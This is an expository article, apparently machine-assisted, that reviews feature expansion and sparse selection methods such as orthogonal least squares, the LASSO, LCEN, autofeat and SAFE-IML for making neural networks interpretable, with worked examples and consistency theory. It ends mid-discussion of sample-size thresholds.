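# Feature Expansion and Sparse Selection for Interpretable Neural Networks: Methods and Evidence

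## The idea and the terms it uses

Feature expansion and sparse selection are two steps for preparing data before fitting a predictive model. Feature expansion builds a much longer list of candidate variables from those in a data set by squaring them, multiplying them together or transforming them in some other way. Sparse selection keeps a few of those candidates and discards the rest. Engineers have used the two steps together for decades to fit equations to measurements. More recently, researchers have also proposed using them to make neural networks easier to understand. Neural networks often predict well, but they store the relation between inputs and output in large numbers of weights that mean little to a reader.

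The proposal rests on the claim that a network given a few well-chosen derived features is easier to explain than one given all the original inputs. Wei (2025), in *SAFE-IML*, a short conference paper from the University of Sheffield, promises "much better interpretability of learning results, as well as models themselves". Part of the case is that fewer features are easier to take in. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, observed that no user can reasonably understand a prediction to which hundreds or thousands of features contribute, even if they can inspect every weight. A list of four or six terms is short enough to read, but whether the reader then understands the network depends heavily on what "understands" means.

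### A small example

Suppose, as Wei does, that three measured quantities determine an output $y$ through

$$y = \theta_1 x_1 + \theta_2 x_2 + \theta_3 x_1 x_2 + \theta_4 x_3^2,$$

where the $\theta$s are fixed numbers. The quantities $x_1$, $x_2$ and $x_3$, as they stand in the data, are the original inputs. The product $x_1x_2$ and the square $x_3^2$ are derived features, or terms, because someone has to compute them from the original inputs.

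An analyst who does not know the equation might write down the three inputs, their three squares and their three pairwise products. These nine candidates form the feature library. A linear model on the original inputs alone is too simple because it cannot represent the product or the square. A model that keeps all nine candidates can express the relation, but it includes five unnecessary terms, and fitting it to noisy data will usually give each of them a small nonzero coefficient. Successful selection sets those five coefficients to zero and leaves a sparse model with four terms.

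### Three meanings of "interpretable"

Lipton (2016), in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, found that researchers use "interpretability" for several distinct ideas, often without saying which, and argued that any claim about interpretability should define the term. Three senses matter for feature selection, and they require different evidence.

One is that a person can simulate the model, which for Lipton means taking the inputs and the parameters and working through every calculation to the prediction in reasonable time. Murdoch, Singh and colleagues (2019), in *Interpretable machine learning*, regard this as a very strong demand, which a model can generally meet only when the features are few and the relation is simple. The four-term equation above meets it easily, but a neural network trained on the same four terms probably does not. The network that Wei trains on the selected terms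 has two fully connected hidden layers, and a reader who knows that $x_3^2$ is an input still cannot work out the output by hand. Shortening the list of inputs makes a model easier to simulate only if the calculation that follows is simple too. The direct way to measure simulatability is to ask people to predict the model's output.

Another sense is that an explanation of a model should credit the right variables, meaning those the model relies on, even if the model is wrong about the world. Murdoch and colleagues call the general property descriptive accuracy, the degree to which an interpretation captures the relationships that a model has learned. Ribeiro and colleagues recall a medical data set in which the patient's ID number correlated heavily with the outcome. A faithful explanation of a classifier that relied on the ID number would rank that number near the top, although it has nothing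 to do with illness. When researchers report that a method found the right variables, they often also mean that the variables match those that generated the data. They can check this in a simulation, where they wrote the equation themselves, but usually not on real data.

The most ambitious sense is that the fitted equation matches the process that produced the data. Accurate fit does not establish this. Wei gives a table of eight observations that the formula $y = 2x_1 + x_2 + 0.5x_1x_2$ reproduces exactly, describes both this formula and a longer one as perfect fits, and prefers the shorter. But $x_3$ equals $x_1^2 + x_2^2$ in every row, so adding any multiple of $x_3 - x_1^2 - x_2^2$ to the short formula leaves the fitted values unchanged. The table therefore cannot show whether $x_3$ plays a part in the process. Preferring the shorter equation is sensible, but it is an assumption about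 the world that does not come from the data.

The same difficulty arises with real data. Lipton notes that the association between vaccination and flu risk may be positive or negative, depending on whether the model also includes indicators of old age, infancy or immunodeficiency. Murdoch and colleagues therefore advise against interpreting the coefficients of a sparse model if small perturbations of the data change which terms are selected.

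### Dividing a prediction among features

The coefficients of a sparse equation are visible in the equation itself, but assigning credit to a neural network's input features requires a separate calculation. A very common one is the Shapley value, which Lloyd Shapley devised in 1953 to divide the proceeds of a cooperative game among its players. *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) built on earlier uses of the Shapley value in regression and introduced a version called SHAP, in which the features are the players and the prediction is the proceeds.

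Let $F$ be the set of all features, and let $v(S)$ be the model's average prediction when only the values of the features in the subset $S$ are known. The Shapley value of feature $i$ is

$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq F \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(|F|-|S|-1)!}{|F|!}\,\bigl[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\bigr].$$

The bracket is the change in the average prediction when the value of feature $i$ becomes known in addition to those in $S$. The fraction is the share of all orderings of the features in which exactly those in $S$ come before $i$. The sum is therefore the average effect of learning the value of feature $i$ over all orderings.

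The short formula above, $f = 2x_1 + x_2 + 0.5x_1x_2$, can serve as an example if the two inputs vary independently and each has an average of 1. The average prediction is then 3.5, and the prediction to explain, for $x_1 = 2$ and $x_2 = 2$, is 8. The expected prediction is 6 when only $x_1$ is known and 5 when only $x_2$ is known. Learning $x_1$ adds 2.5 if it comes first and 3 if it comes second, so its Shapley value is the average, 2.75. Learning $x_2$ adds 1.5 or 2, so its value is 1.75. The two values sum to 4.5, which is the difference between 8 and 3.5. Lundberg and Lee call this property local accuracy. They showed that, among explanations that give each feature one number and add the numbers up, only Shapley values satisfy local accuracy and two further conditions, which are that an absent feature gets zero and that a feature never loses credit when the model changes so that its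 contribution grows or stays the same.

The same example shows how a derived feature might reveal an interaction in an explanation. The product term accounts for 1.5 of the 4.5, and the calculation splits that amount evenly between the two inputs. A reader who sees only 2.75 and 1.75 cannot tell that the inputs interact. If the product is added as a feature, the model becomes linear in three features, and Lundberg and Lee's rule for linear models multiplies each feature's coefficient by its distance from the average. The rule assigns 2 to $x_1$, 1 to $x_2$ and 1.5 to the product, so the explanation now lists the interaction separately. (The rule assumes that features vary independently, which a product and its own factors do not.) A short list of features also saves computation, because exact Shapley values need $v$ for every subset of the features. Four features have 16 subsets, and 21 have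 more than two million.

LIME, introduced by Ribeiro and colleagues, explains a model's prediction for a single input. It generates many altered copies of the input, records the model's prediction for each, and fits a linear model with few features to those predictions, giving the most weight to the copies closest to the original. The linear model's coefficients are the explanation, and they may not hold for other inputs.

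### Why expansion might help, and why it might hurt

Feature expansion is attractive because it moves the nonlinearity out of the model and into the features. A curve or an interaction that a network would otherwise encode in its weights becomes a sum of named terms, each with a coefficient. In principle this sacrifices little flexibility, because polynomials can approximate any continuous function as closely as one likes, a property that Chen, Billings and Luo (1989) relied on in *Orthogonal least squares methods and their application to non-linear system identification*. Because the unknown coefficients enter linearly, ordinary least squares can estimate them once the analyst knows which terms to include.

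Good features can simplify what remains for the model to do. Murdoch and colleagues describe a project to detect clouds in satellite images of the Arctic, where cloud and ice look much alike. A simple classifier reached high accuracy with only three features. The researchers arrived at these features by exploring the data and talking to climate scientists, whereas a routine that multiplies every column by every other column uses no such knowledge. The case is therefore better evidence for well-designed features than for mechanical expansion.

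Such a routine also produces a great many candidate terms. A library of all polynomial terms up to the third degree, including the constant, has 20 terms for three inputs, 2,024 for 21 inputs and nearly 168 million for 1,000. Chen and colleagues warned that most of the terms in a full library may be redundant and that polynomial terms are often highly correlated. Between 0 and 1, for instance, $x^2$ and $x^3$ rise together, so a selection routine can mistake one for the other and produce the wrong equation with little loss of predictive accuracy.

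Even the correct terms may be hard to interpret. Lipton uses "decomposability" for the property that each input, parameter and calculation has an intuitive meaning, and points out that linear models lose it when they depend on heavily engineered features. Deep networks tend to take raw or lightly processed inputs, which at least mean something by themselves. Multiplying age by the square of blood pressure turns two familiar quantities into an unfamiliar one, however well it predicts. Ribeiro and colleagues went in the opposite direction from expansion. Their method, LIME, explains a text classifier using the presence or absence of words, even if the classifier itself uses features that people can't interpret.

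Feature expansion complicates a common argument for sparsity. Many researchers hold that the sparse models produced by the LASSO, a form of linear regression that penalises the absolute size of coefficients and so sets many of them to zero, are more interpretable than dense ones. As Lipton reports it, this comparison is between models "learned on the same inputs", but expansion changes the inputs. A network that uses six polynomial terms has fewer inputs than one that uses 21 measurements, though the terms are less familiar, so the number of inputs alone is not enough to tell which network a person will understand better.

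### An old procedure with a new name

*Polynomial Theory of Complex Systems* (Ivakhnenko, 1971) had already combined expansion, selection and a layered network. Ivakhnenko compared his method to plant breeding. Each unit in the first layer fits a quadratic polynomial to one pair of inputs. The method then ranks the units by their accuracy on separate data and passes only the outputs of the most accurate ones to the next layer. In a model of the British economy, he began with 14 variables, fitted a polynomial to each of the 91 pairs, kept the 14 best results, paired those again, and continued for six layers. The degree doubles with each layer, so the final polynomial had degree 64. He reported an error of 2.71 percent. He also said that his method produces an equation in which "every coefficient is the true weight of the argument associated with it".

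That is a claim to have found the real process, and the evidence for it was thin. Ivakhnenko had thirteen data points, ten for fitting and three for testing, and he used the same three points to choose the survivors at each layer and to calculate the error figure. His forecast of one economic index for 1969 was 0.698, against a true value of 0.691. The plain trend line that the model was supposed to improve on gave 0.686, which was slightly closer. No one could simulate such a model either, because by his own account the forecast required coefficients accurate to at least 15 decimal places.

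Chen and colleagues, also at Sheffield, worked in system identification, the branch of engineering that infers equations from recorded inputs and outputs. They wrote out the whole polynomial library and selected terms from it by orthogonal least squares, which separates each candidate's contribution from that of the terms already chosen. They wanted compact models for prediction and for designing controllers. In 1996, Robert Tibshirani introduced the LASSO, which selects terms using a penalty.

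SAFE-IML ("Sparsity-Aware Feature Extraction for Interpretable Machine Learning") combines these pieces. Its first stage expands the inputs into polynomial terms, up to the third degree, and selects among them with an existing algorithm. Wei lists orthogonal least squares and the LASSO as options. The second stage trains a regression network on the selected terms and explains that network with SHAP. The name dates from 2025, but the expansion and selection are decades older, and Wei cites the 1989 paper among the sources. The newer part is the addition of the second-stage network, which also makes the claim about interpretability harder to judge, since the first stage has already produced a readable equation. Wei adds the network because it might predict better than the equation, and because SHAP can then show how much each term and each original input matters.

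## How expansion and selection are carried out

### Building the feature library

The library limits everything that follows, because selection can discard candidates but cannot add new ones. SAFE-IML uses polynomials. Wei starts from a constant and the $n$ original inputs, then adds every product of two inputs, squares included, and every product of three. These groups contain $1$, $n$, $n(n+1)/2$ and $n(n+1)(n+2)/6$ terms, which add up to

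$$M = \frac{(n+1)(n+2)(n+3)}{6}.$$

*Model Structure Selection Using an Integrated Forward Orthogonal Search Algorithm* (Wei and Billings, 2006) gives the number of terms in a polynomial library with $n$ inputs and maximum degree $\ell$ as $(n+\ell)!/(n!\,\ell!)$. With 21 inputs and a maximum degree of 3, the library has 2,024 terms, of which 1,771 are cubic. Leaving out the cubic terms reduces it to 253. With 1,000 inputs, the same change reduces it from about 168 million terms to 501,501. Wei thinks the smaller library can often work well.

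In system identification, the original inputs are often past values of the same few signals, so $n$ grows quickly even for a simple system. In an example from Chen and colleagues, a system with one input and one output, each recorded at its last ten time steps, has 20 variables and 1,771 candidate terms up to the third degree. In their experience, about ten terms were usually enough.

A large library also takes a lot of memory and computing time. Fifty samples of 168 million terms, stored as double-precision numbers, take up about 67 gigabytes. Chen and colleagues pointed out that one version of their algorithm avoids storing the library, because it can compute each column from the data when needed and then discard it. This saves memory but not time, since the algorithm still has to test every candidate. Wei lists the computing load as a limitation of SAFE-IML.

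Polynomials also leave out many common relations. Kepler's third law says that a planet's orbital period is proportional to $a^{3/2}$, where $a$ is half the long axis of its orbit, and no polynomial library contains that term. The selection method LCEN (Seber and Braatz, 2024) includes it in its library. At degree 1, the library has a constant and, for each input, the input itself, its logarithm, its square root and its reciprocal. Higher degrees add powers, products and mixed terms such as $\ln x / x$. Three inputs give 13 terms at degree 1, 37 at degree 2 and 75 at degree 3, compared with 4, 10 and 20 for plain polynomials. Because the library uses logarithms and square roots, the inputs must be positive.

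The widest library of the three comes from autofeat, a software package for industrial and scientific data that Horn, Pack and Rieger (2019) describe in *The autofeat Python Library for Automated Feature Engineering and Selection*. It applies functions such as the logarithm, the exponential, the reciprocal and the cube to each input, then adds, subtracts or multiplies every pair of the results. A third step can apply functions again. Three inputs produce about 20 new features after one step, 750 after two and more than 4,000 after three. On a data set of Boston house prices with 13 inputs and 506 rows, three steps produced 54,631 features, of which the package kept 21.

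Autofeat removes some of the nonsensical candidates before it uses the output. It simplifies each formula algebraically to find duplicates. If the user supplies physical units, it also excludes formulas that combine incompatible ones, such as a temperature subtracted from a volume. The unit check restores a little of the subject knowledge that mechanical expansion lacks. Horn and colleagues found that ratios of features are often useful, and a polynomial library does not include them.

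All three methods build the whole library before selecting from it. The alternative is to grow the library in rounds and prune it after each one, as Ivakhnenko did with his layers. Pruning early saves memory, but Horn and colleagues warn that it may remove an input that would have been useful later in a more complex term.

### Choosing terms one at a time

One way to select terms is to fit every possible subset and compare the results. However, $n$ candidates have $2^n$ subsets, and *Orthogonal Floating Search Algorithms* (2019) describes this search as often intractable even for moderate $n$. Nine candidates have 512 subsets, while 2,024 candidates have about $10^{609}$. Forward selection is a shortcut that finds the best single term, then the best term to add to it, and so on, without revisiting earlier choices. Choosing six terms from 2,024 this way takes 12,129 comparisons.

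The difficulty is that candidates overlap. If $x^2$ is already in the model, most of what $x^3$ could explain may already be explained, so its correlation with the output exaggerates its value. Orthogonal least squares deals with this by removing the overlap before it scores a candidate. Write $y$ for the column of measured outputs and $\varphi$ for the column of values of a candidate term. Suppose that the algorithm has already chosen $m-1$ terms and turned them into columns $q_1, \dots, q_{m-1}$ that are orthogonal, meaning that the product of any two of them, summed over the samples, is zero. It first subtracts from the candidate everything that those columns can reproduce:

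$$q = \varphi - \sum_{k=1}^{m-1} \frac{\varphi^{\top} q_k}{q_k^{\top} q_k}\, q_k .$$

What remains, $q$, is the new information in the candidate. The error reduction ratio (ERR) is the share of the output's sum of squares that this remainder accounts for:

$$\mathrm{ERR} = \frac{(y^{\top} q)^2}{(y^{\top} y)(q^{\top} q)} .$$

The algorithm computes this ratio for every remaining candidate, adds the candidate with the highest ratio to the model, and repeats. Because the columns are orthogonal, the ratios of the chosen terms add up to the share of $y^{\top}y$ that the whole model explains. The last step converts the coefficients of the orthogonal columns into coefficients of the original terms. This takes little computation because each orthogonal column involves only its own term and those chosen before it. The resulting coefficients are the same as those from an ordinary least squares fit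 on the chosen terms.

Chen and colleagues stop adding terms when the unexplained share, one minus the sum of the ratios, falls below a tolerance. The right tolerance depends on how much of the output is noise, which the analyst usually does not know, so they suggest finding it by trial and error. As an alternative, they offer a version of Akaike's information criterion, a score that penalises each added term. With $N$ samples and $m$ terms, the score is $N \log \hat\sigma^2 + 4m$, where $\hat\sigma^2$ is the average squared error, and selection stops when it reaches its minimum. With 100 samples, a new term lowers the score only if it cuts the squared error by at least about 4 percent.

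### The eight-row table

Wei's table has only eight observations, so a reader can follow the whole procedure by hand. The formula $y = 2x_1 + x_2 + 0.5x_1x_2$ fits them exactly, and $x_3$ equals $x_1^2 + x_2^2$ in every one.

| Row | $x_1$ | $x_2$ | $x_3$ | $y$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 3 | 0 | 2 | 4 | 2 |
| 4 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| 5 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 3.5 |
| 6 | 1 | 2 | 5 | 5 |
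| 7 | 2 | 0 | 4 | 4 |
| 8 | 2 | 1 | 5 | 6 |

Wei does not report error reduction ratios for this table, but they are easy to calculate. The library here contains the three inputs, their squares and their pairwise products, but no constant. The sum of squares of the output $y$ is 98.25. The sum of the products of $x_3$ and $y$ is 89, and the sum of squares of $x_3$ is 88, so the ratio for $x_3$ at the first step is $89^2/(98.25 \times 88)$, or 91.6 percent. The same calculation for every candidate at every step gives the following percentages.

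| Candidate | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 | Step 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $x_1$ | 86.07 | **5.42** | – | – |
| $x_2$ | 55.54 | 0.99 | **2.27** | – |
| $x_3$ | **91.61** | – | – | – |
| $x_1^2$ | 74.16 | 2.82 | 1.22 | 0.00 |
| $x_2^2$ | 43.10 | 2.82 | 1.22 | 0.00 |
| $x_3^2$ | 86.08 | 0.29 | 0.02 | 0.67 |
| $x_1x_2$ | 73.54 | 3.07 | 2.03 | **0.69** |
| $x_1x_3$ | 83.29 | 3.20 | 0.08 | 0.39 |
| $x_2x_3$ | 56.75 | 1.70 | 1.62 | 0.39 |

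The algorithm therefore picks $x_3$ first, although the formula does not contain it. Because $x_3$ is the sum of the two squared inputs, it is large whenever either input is large, so it approximates $y$ better than $x_1$ or $x_2$ alone. The algorithm then picks $x_1$, $x_2$ and finally $x_1x_2$, and after these four steps the selected features fit $y$ exactly.

Refitting the coefficients after each step gives these equations:

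$$\begin{aligned}
y &\approx 1.01\,x_3\\
y &\approx 0.64\,x_3 + 1.27\,x_1\\
y &\approx -0.11\,x_3 + 2.39\,x_1 + 1.39\,x_2\\
y &= 0\,x_3 + 2\,x_1 + x_2 + 0.5\,x_1x_2
\end{aligned}$$

The coefficient of $x_3$ shrinks, turns negative and ends at exactly zero. The term with 91.6 percent of the credit is absent from the final equation, and the product that belongs in the formula has 0.7 percent. Ranking causes by these ratios would therefore put them in almost the reverse of the correct order.

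The selected equation depends heavily on the stopping rule. A tolerance of 1 percent would end the search after three terms, because they explain 99.3 percent of the sum of squares. The resulting equation would omit the interaction and wrongly include a small negative effect of $x_3$. The last choice, at step 4, was also sensitive to noise. The ratio was 0.69 percent for $x_1x_2$ and 0.67 percent for $x_3^2$, so a small measurement error could reverse their order.

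### What the error reduction ratio depends on

Part of the 91.6 percent arises because the ratio does not subtract averages. Wei and Billings identify the ratio as a squared correlation computed on uncentred data. In the eight-row table, a constant column of ones, which carries no information about any input, would score 70.3 percent at the first step only because the outputs are mostly positive. Subtracting the averages from the output and from every candidate lowers the scores but does not help the search in this case, because the highest first-step score, 77.0 percent, then goes to $x_1x_3$, which is not in the formula either.

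The ratio also depends on which terms came earlier. Each term gets credit only for what its predecessors left over, so a true term that enters late can look negligible. Wei and Billings show this with 1,000 samples from the equation

$$y(t) = u(t-1) + 0.8u(t-2) - 1.7y(t-1) - 0.8y(t-2) + e(t),$$

where $u$ is the input signal, $e$ is noise and $t$ counts time steps. From ten candidates the algorithm chose eight, namely the four true terms and four others. The false term $y(t-4)$ came third with a ratio of 3.0 percent. The true term $y(t-2)$ came last with 0.03 percent, although its coefficient is $-0.8$. As in the eight-row table, refitting sorted this out to a large extent, since none of the four false terms had a coefficient above 0.021 in size. A significance test on the coefficients then removed them. The coefficients after refitting were a much better guide to the true equation than the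 order of selection.

Refitting does not always help, because different equations can describe the same data equally well. Wei and Billings also simulated $y(t) = 0.7y(t-1) - 0.1y(t-2) + u(t-1)$ one hundred times without any noise, using an input that changed slowly. The algorithm selected the three correct terms in only 16 runs. The most frequent result, in 35 runs, was

$$y(t) = u(t-1) + 0.7u(t-2) + 0.39y(t-2) - 0.07y(t-3).$$

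This follows from the true equation, although it looks like a different system. Writing the true equation for the previous time step and substituting it for $y(t-1)$ gives exactly these four terms. Both equations produce the same output for any input, so comparing how well they fit the data cannot distinguish them. When Wei and Billings used a faster-changing input, the algorithm found the original three terms.

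Even when the equation is correct, a term's ERR value can change from one data set to another. In *NonSysId*, Gunawardena, Lang and He (2025) simulated a nine-term equation for an electric motor, once with random noise as the input and once with a sum of sine waves. Their software recovered all nine terms with the right coefficients both times. With the random input, the previous output $y(t-1)$ had an ERR of 95 percent and the product $y(t-2)u(t-2)$ had 0.003 percent. With the sine waves, the previous output fell to about 10 percent and the product rose to 90 percent. An ERR value therefore describes how much a term helped to fit one data set when the terms were added in one particular order, and Wei's interpretation of it as importance should be qualified accordingly.

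Gunawardena and colleagues list redundant terms, wrong terms and overfitting among the known weaknesses of selection by ERR. Their package instead chooses the term that most reduces the leave-one-out error, which is measured by predicting each sample from a model fitted to the others. It then runs each candidate model forward on its own predictions and discards the unstable ones. This protects against terms that only fit noise, but it cannot distinguish between equations that always give the same output.

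### Penalising coefficients instead

The LASSO considers all candidates together. It looks for the coefficients $\theta_j$ that minimise

$$\frac{1}{2}\sum_{t=1}^{N}\Bigl(y(t) - \sum_{j=1}^{M}\theta_j\varphi_j(t)\Bigr)^2 + \lambda\sum_{j=1}^{M}|\theta_j| .$$

The first part is the squared error, and the second is a penalty on the size of the coefficients. A larger $\lambda$ penalizes coefficients more heavily and leaves fewer of them nonzero. Analysts usually choose $\lambda$ by cross-validation, which means fitting the model on part of the data, measuring its error on the rest, and repeating this for different splits and values of $\lambda$.

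A single term shows why the penalty produces exact zeros. If the term's values have a sum of squares of 1 and ordinary least squares gives it the coefficient $b$, the LASSO moves $b$ towards zero by $\lambda$, stopping if it reaches zero. With $\lambda = 0.3$, a coefficient of 2 becomes 1.7 and a coefficient of 0.2 becomes 0. A penalty on squared coefficients instead divides $b$ by a fixed number, so a small coefficient gets smaller but never reaches zero.

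The LASSO makes the coefficients of the terms it keeps too small, as in the example, where it reduced the correct coefficient of 2. Its penalty also depends on units. Changing an input from metres to millimetres divides its coefficient by 1,000, so the penalty on it almost disappears. Analysts therefore rescale all candidate terms before fitting. Units do not affect ERR, because multiplying a term by a constant leaves the ratio unchanged.

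Seber and Braatz summarise further criticisms of the LASSO from the literature. It can keep irrelevant variables, it cannot select more terms than there are samples, and it tends to keep only one of two closely correlated variables. The last problem is particularly important after expansion, which produces many near-duplicate variables.

Sparse Bayesian learning, which Michael Tipping described in 2001, sets coefficients to zero in another way. It assumes that each coefficient comes from a bell-shaped distribution centred on zero, with its own width. The method then adjusts the widths and the noise level to make the observed outputs as probable as possible after averaging over the coefficients. If a term does not help to explain the data, its best width is zero, which fixes the coefficient at zero and removes the term. The analyst does not have to choose a $\lambda$, and each surviving coefficient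 comes with an estimate of its uncertainty. But the calculation is harder than the LASSO's, and it can settle on a solution that is not the best overall.

### The sequences in LCEN and autofeat

LCEN (LASSO, clip, elastic net) uses the LASSO as a first filter and then estimates the coefficients again. The user supplies rescaled data and lists of possible settings, and the algorithm proceeds as follows.

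1. Fit the LASSO for every combination of penalty strength and library degree (and, for time series, the number of past steps to include). Keep the degree with the lowest cross-validation error.
2. Clip the result by removing every term whose coefficient is smaller than a cutoff.
3. Fit an elastic net to the remaining terms, again using cross-validation to choose the settings.
4. Clip again with the same cutoff.

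The elastic net penalizes both the absolute size of the coefficients and their squares. The squared penalty tends to spread weight over correlated terms, where the LASSO would keep one and drop the others. Most of the library is gone by the second fit, so that fit can also use a much weaker penalty, which reverses much of the shrinkage. In a test on data computed from the relativistic energy equation, Seber and Braatz found that stopping after step 2 selected the right terms but left coefficient errors of up to 40 percent, compared with at most about 0.1 percent for the full sequence.

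The elastic net works only on the terms left after the LASSO and the first clip, so it cannot restore a correlated term that the LASSO dropped. The number of terms in an LCEN model also depends partly on the cutoff the analyst chooses. A higher cutoff produces a shorter but usually less accurate equation.

Autofeat selects from a larger library, often with many more features than samples. It first removes new features that correlate highly with an original input or a simpler feature, which favours $x$ over a complicated expression that behaves like $x$. It then fits a LASSO-type model to the remaining features and takes those with the largest coefficients as a provisional set. Horn and colleagues found that a single fit often misses relevant features when the library contains many related ones. The package therefore splits the other features into chunks and fits a new model to each chunk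 together with the provisional set, keeping the number of features in each fit below half the number of samples. It then fits another model to the combined features selected in these fits, which gives the result of one round.

autofeat adds noise features to the data to decide how large a coefficient a real feature needs in order to be kept. Some noise features are random numbers, and others are real columns with their values shuffled, which keeps the values realistic but removes their connection with the output. The largest coefficient among the noise features shows what chance alone can produce, so the package keeps only real features with larger coefficients. It repeats the whole selection on several random subsamples and pools the results. Where two pooled features are highly correlated, it keeps the one selected in more rounds. A final fit then selects the features for use in a linear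 model, typically a few dozen.

The repeated rounds address Murdoch and colleagues' concern that small changes in the data may change which terms are kept, since a feature that appears in most rounds is at least stable. The noise threshold is also easier to justify than an arbitrary cutoff, but it only guards against features unrelated to the output. In Wei's table, $x_3$ is strongly related to the output and would probably pass.

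### The two stages of SAFE-IML

LCEN and autofeat both end with an equation that is linear in the selected terms. SAFE-IML has such an equation after its first stage and then continues. Wei draws the first stage as a neural network with three layers, in which the original inputs enter, a middle layer holds the expanded library, and a last layer holds the $m$ selected terms $z_1, \dots, z_m$. The diagram also has an error signal that runs back from the output and serves to refine the coefficients, which Wei considers useful mainly for time series. The calculation is still expansion followed by selection, and the prediction is the weighted sum

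$$\hat y = \sum_{k=1}^{m}\theta_k z_k .$$

The first stage is thus an ordinary polynomial regression.

The second-stage network receives only the values of the selected terms, without the coefficients $\theta_k$. Unlike the weighted sum, it can transform and combine the terms nonlinearly, so it might recover some structure that the polynomial library missed. Wei allows more than two hidden layers when necessary, and accepts that each extra layer makes the model harder to interpret. SHAP then assigns each selected term a share of the network's predictions, either for single samples or averaged over many.

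SHAP assigns credit to terms such as $x_{20}$ and $x_{20}x_{21}$. Wei also wants to learn how much the original inputs matter, but does not give a rule for dividing a product's credit between its factors. The terms also depend on each other. One of Wei's selected sets contains both $x_2$ and $x_2x_5^2$, and the product must be zero whenever $x_2$ is zero. A version of SHAP that varies the two separately will evaluate the network at combinations of values that can never occur.

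In the eight-row table, orthogonal least squares selects $x_3$, $x_1$, $x_2$ and $x_1x_2$, but the first-stage equation then gives $x_3$ a coefficient of zero. Wei describes no step that removes such a term before the second stage, so all four terms would become inputs to the network. The network could learn to use $x_3$, which follows the output closely, and SHAP would then attribute part of the output to it. That attribution could describe the network accurately, but it would still contradict the first-stage equation.

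## What theory says about finding the right terms

In the eight-row table, orthogonal least squares selected a false term, $x_3$, first. The LASSO can also select false terms, and statisticians know fairly precisely when it does. Most of their results concern selection consistency. A method is consistent if the probability that it selects all the true terms and no others approaches 1 as the number of samples grows, so a consistent method may still select the wrong terms from a finite sample.

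### The irrepresentable condition

Zhao and Yu (2006), in *On Model Selection Consistency of Lasso*, studied outputs that are a weighted sum of a few library terms plus random noise. Suppose that the analyst has subtracted the average from every term and scaled all terms to the same variance. Let $C_{11}$ be the matrix of correlations among the true terms, and $C_{21}$ the correlations of the false terms with the true ones. The irrepresentable condition requires, for every false term,

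$$\bigl|\,C_{21}\,C_{11}^{-1}\,\operatorname{sign}(\theta_{\text{true}})\,\bigr| \le 1-\eta ,$$

where $\operatorname{sign}(\theta_{\text{true}})$ lists the signs of the true coefficients as $+1$ or $-1$, and $\eta$ is some fixed margin above zero.

Each row of $C_{21}C_{11}^{-1}$ contains the weights from a regression of one false term on the true terms. The condition holds if, for each row, the sum of the weights lies between $-1$ and $1$ by a small margin, after reversing the sign of any weight whose true term has a negative coefficient.

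The LASSO can select false terms because its penalty shrinks the coefficients of true terms, which leaves part of the true signal in the residual. At the solution, multiplying any retained term by the residual and summing over the samples gives exactly $\lambda$ or $-\lambda$, depending on the sign of its coefficient. A term stays out only if its sum is at most $\lambda$ in size. For example, a false term might consist of two thirds of one true term, two thirds of another and some unrelated noise. If both true coefficients are positive and the false term is left out, its sum is about $\tfrac{2}{3}\lambda + \tfrac{2}{3}\lambda = \tfrac{4}{3}\lambda$. This exceeds $\lambda$, so the LASSO selects the false term.

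Zhao and Yu simulated this case with 1,000 samples. With true coefficients of 2 and 3, the LASSO picked the false variable first and never dropped it. With coefficients of $-2$ and 3, the two weights cancelled, and the LASSO removed the false variable at a suitable $\lambda$. They proved that, for a library of fixed size, the condition is sufficient for consistency and a version without the margin is necessary. If a library violates the weaker version, more data will not make the LASSO reliable at any $\lambda$.

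The eight-row table violates it. Regressing $x_3$ on $x_1$, $x_2$ and $x_1x_2$, with all columns scaled to the same sum of squares, gives weights that add up to 1.15. Subtracting the averages first raises the total to 1.59.

The condition holds whenever every correlation in the library is safely below $1/(2s-1)$ in absolute value, where $s$ is the number of true terms. The limit is 0.14 for four true terms and 0.09 for six. Larger correlations do not always violate the condition, so Zhao and Yu drew random correlation matrices and counted how many satisfied it. With 32 candidates, 83 percent did when four terms were true and 22 percent when eight were. With 256 candidates and 32 true terms, 19.5 percent did. The correlations in these matrices scatter around zero, whereas many in a polynomial library are high by construction.

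### Correlation among powers and products

Let $x$ be uniform on $(0,1)$. The average of $x^k$ is then $1/(k+1)$, which gives

$$\operatorname{cov}(x,x^2)=\tfrac14-\tfrac12\cdot\tfrac13=\tfrac1{12},\qquad \operatorname{var}(x)=\tfrac1{12},\qquad \operatorname{var}(x^2)=\tfrac15-\tfrac19=\tfrac4{45},$$

and therefore

$$\operatorname{corr}(x,x^2)=\frac{1/12}{\sqrt{(1/12)(4/45)}}=\sqrt{\tfrac{15}{16}}\approx 0.97 .$$

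If $x$ is uniform on $(-1,1)$ instead, $x$ and $x^2$ are uncorrelated, but the correlation between $x$ and $x^3$ is 0.92.

A false term that has a correlation of 0.97 with a single true term still satisfies the condition, because 0.97 is below 1. The condition can fail when a false term is correlated with several true ones. Suppose $y = x_1 + x_2$, with both inputs independent and uniform on $(0,1)$, and the library also contains $x_1x_2$. The product has a correlation of 0.65 with each input, and the two weights add up to 1.31, above the limit of 1. The LASSO will therefore tend to include an interaction term that is not in the true relation, even with unlimited data.

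In this case, the analyst can fix the problem by subtracting 0.5 from each input before multiplying, which makes the product uncorrelated with both inputs. Centring and rescaling the columns after multiplying would not help, because it leaves their correlations unchanged. Centring the inputs is not always enough. One counterexample has three independent inputs, uniform on $(-1,1)$, and $y = x_1^3 + x_1x_2^2 + x_1x_3^2$. This is $x_1$ times the squared length of the vector $(x_1,x_2,x_3)$, a plausible form for one component of a force. Regressing the false term $x_1$ on the three true terms gives weights that add up to 1.04, so the condition narrowly fails.

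Another option is to replace $x^3$ with $x^3 - 0.6x$, which is uncorrelated with $x$ on $(-1,1)$. But a relation that contains only $x^3$ then needs two terms instead of one, so changing the library can make a sparse equation less sparse.

### How many samples

Wainwright (2006), in *Sharp thresholds for high-dimensional and noisy recovery of sparsity*, worked out how much data the LASSO needs when the condition holds. For $M$ independent candidates with bell-shaped (Gaussian) distributions, of which $s$ are true, the threshold number of samples is

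$$N = 2s\log(M-s) + s + 1 .$$

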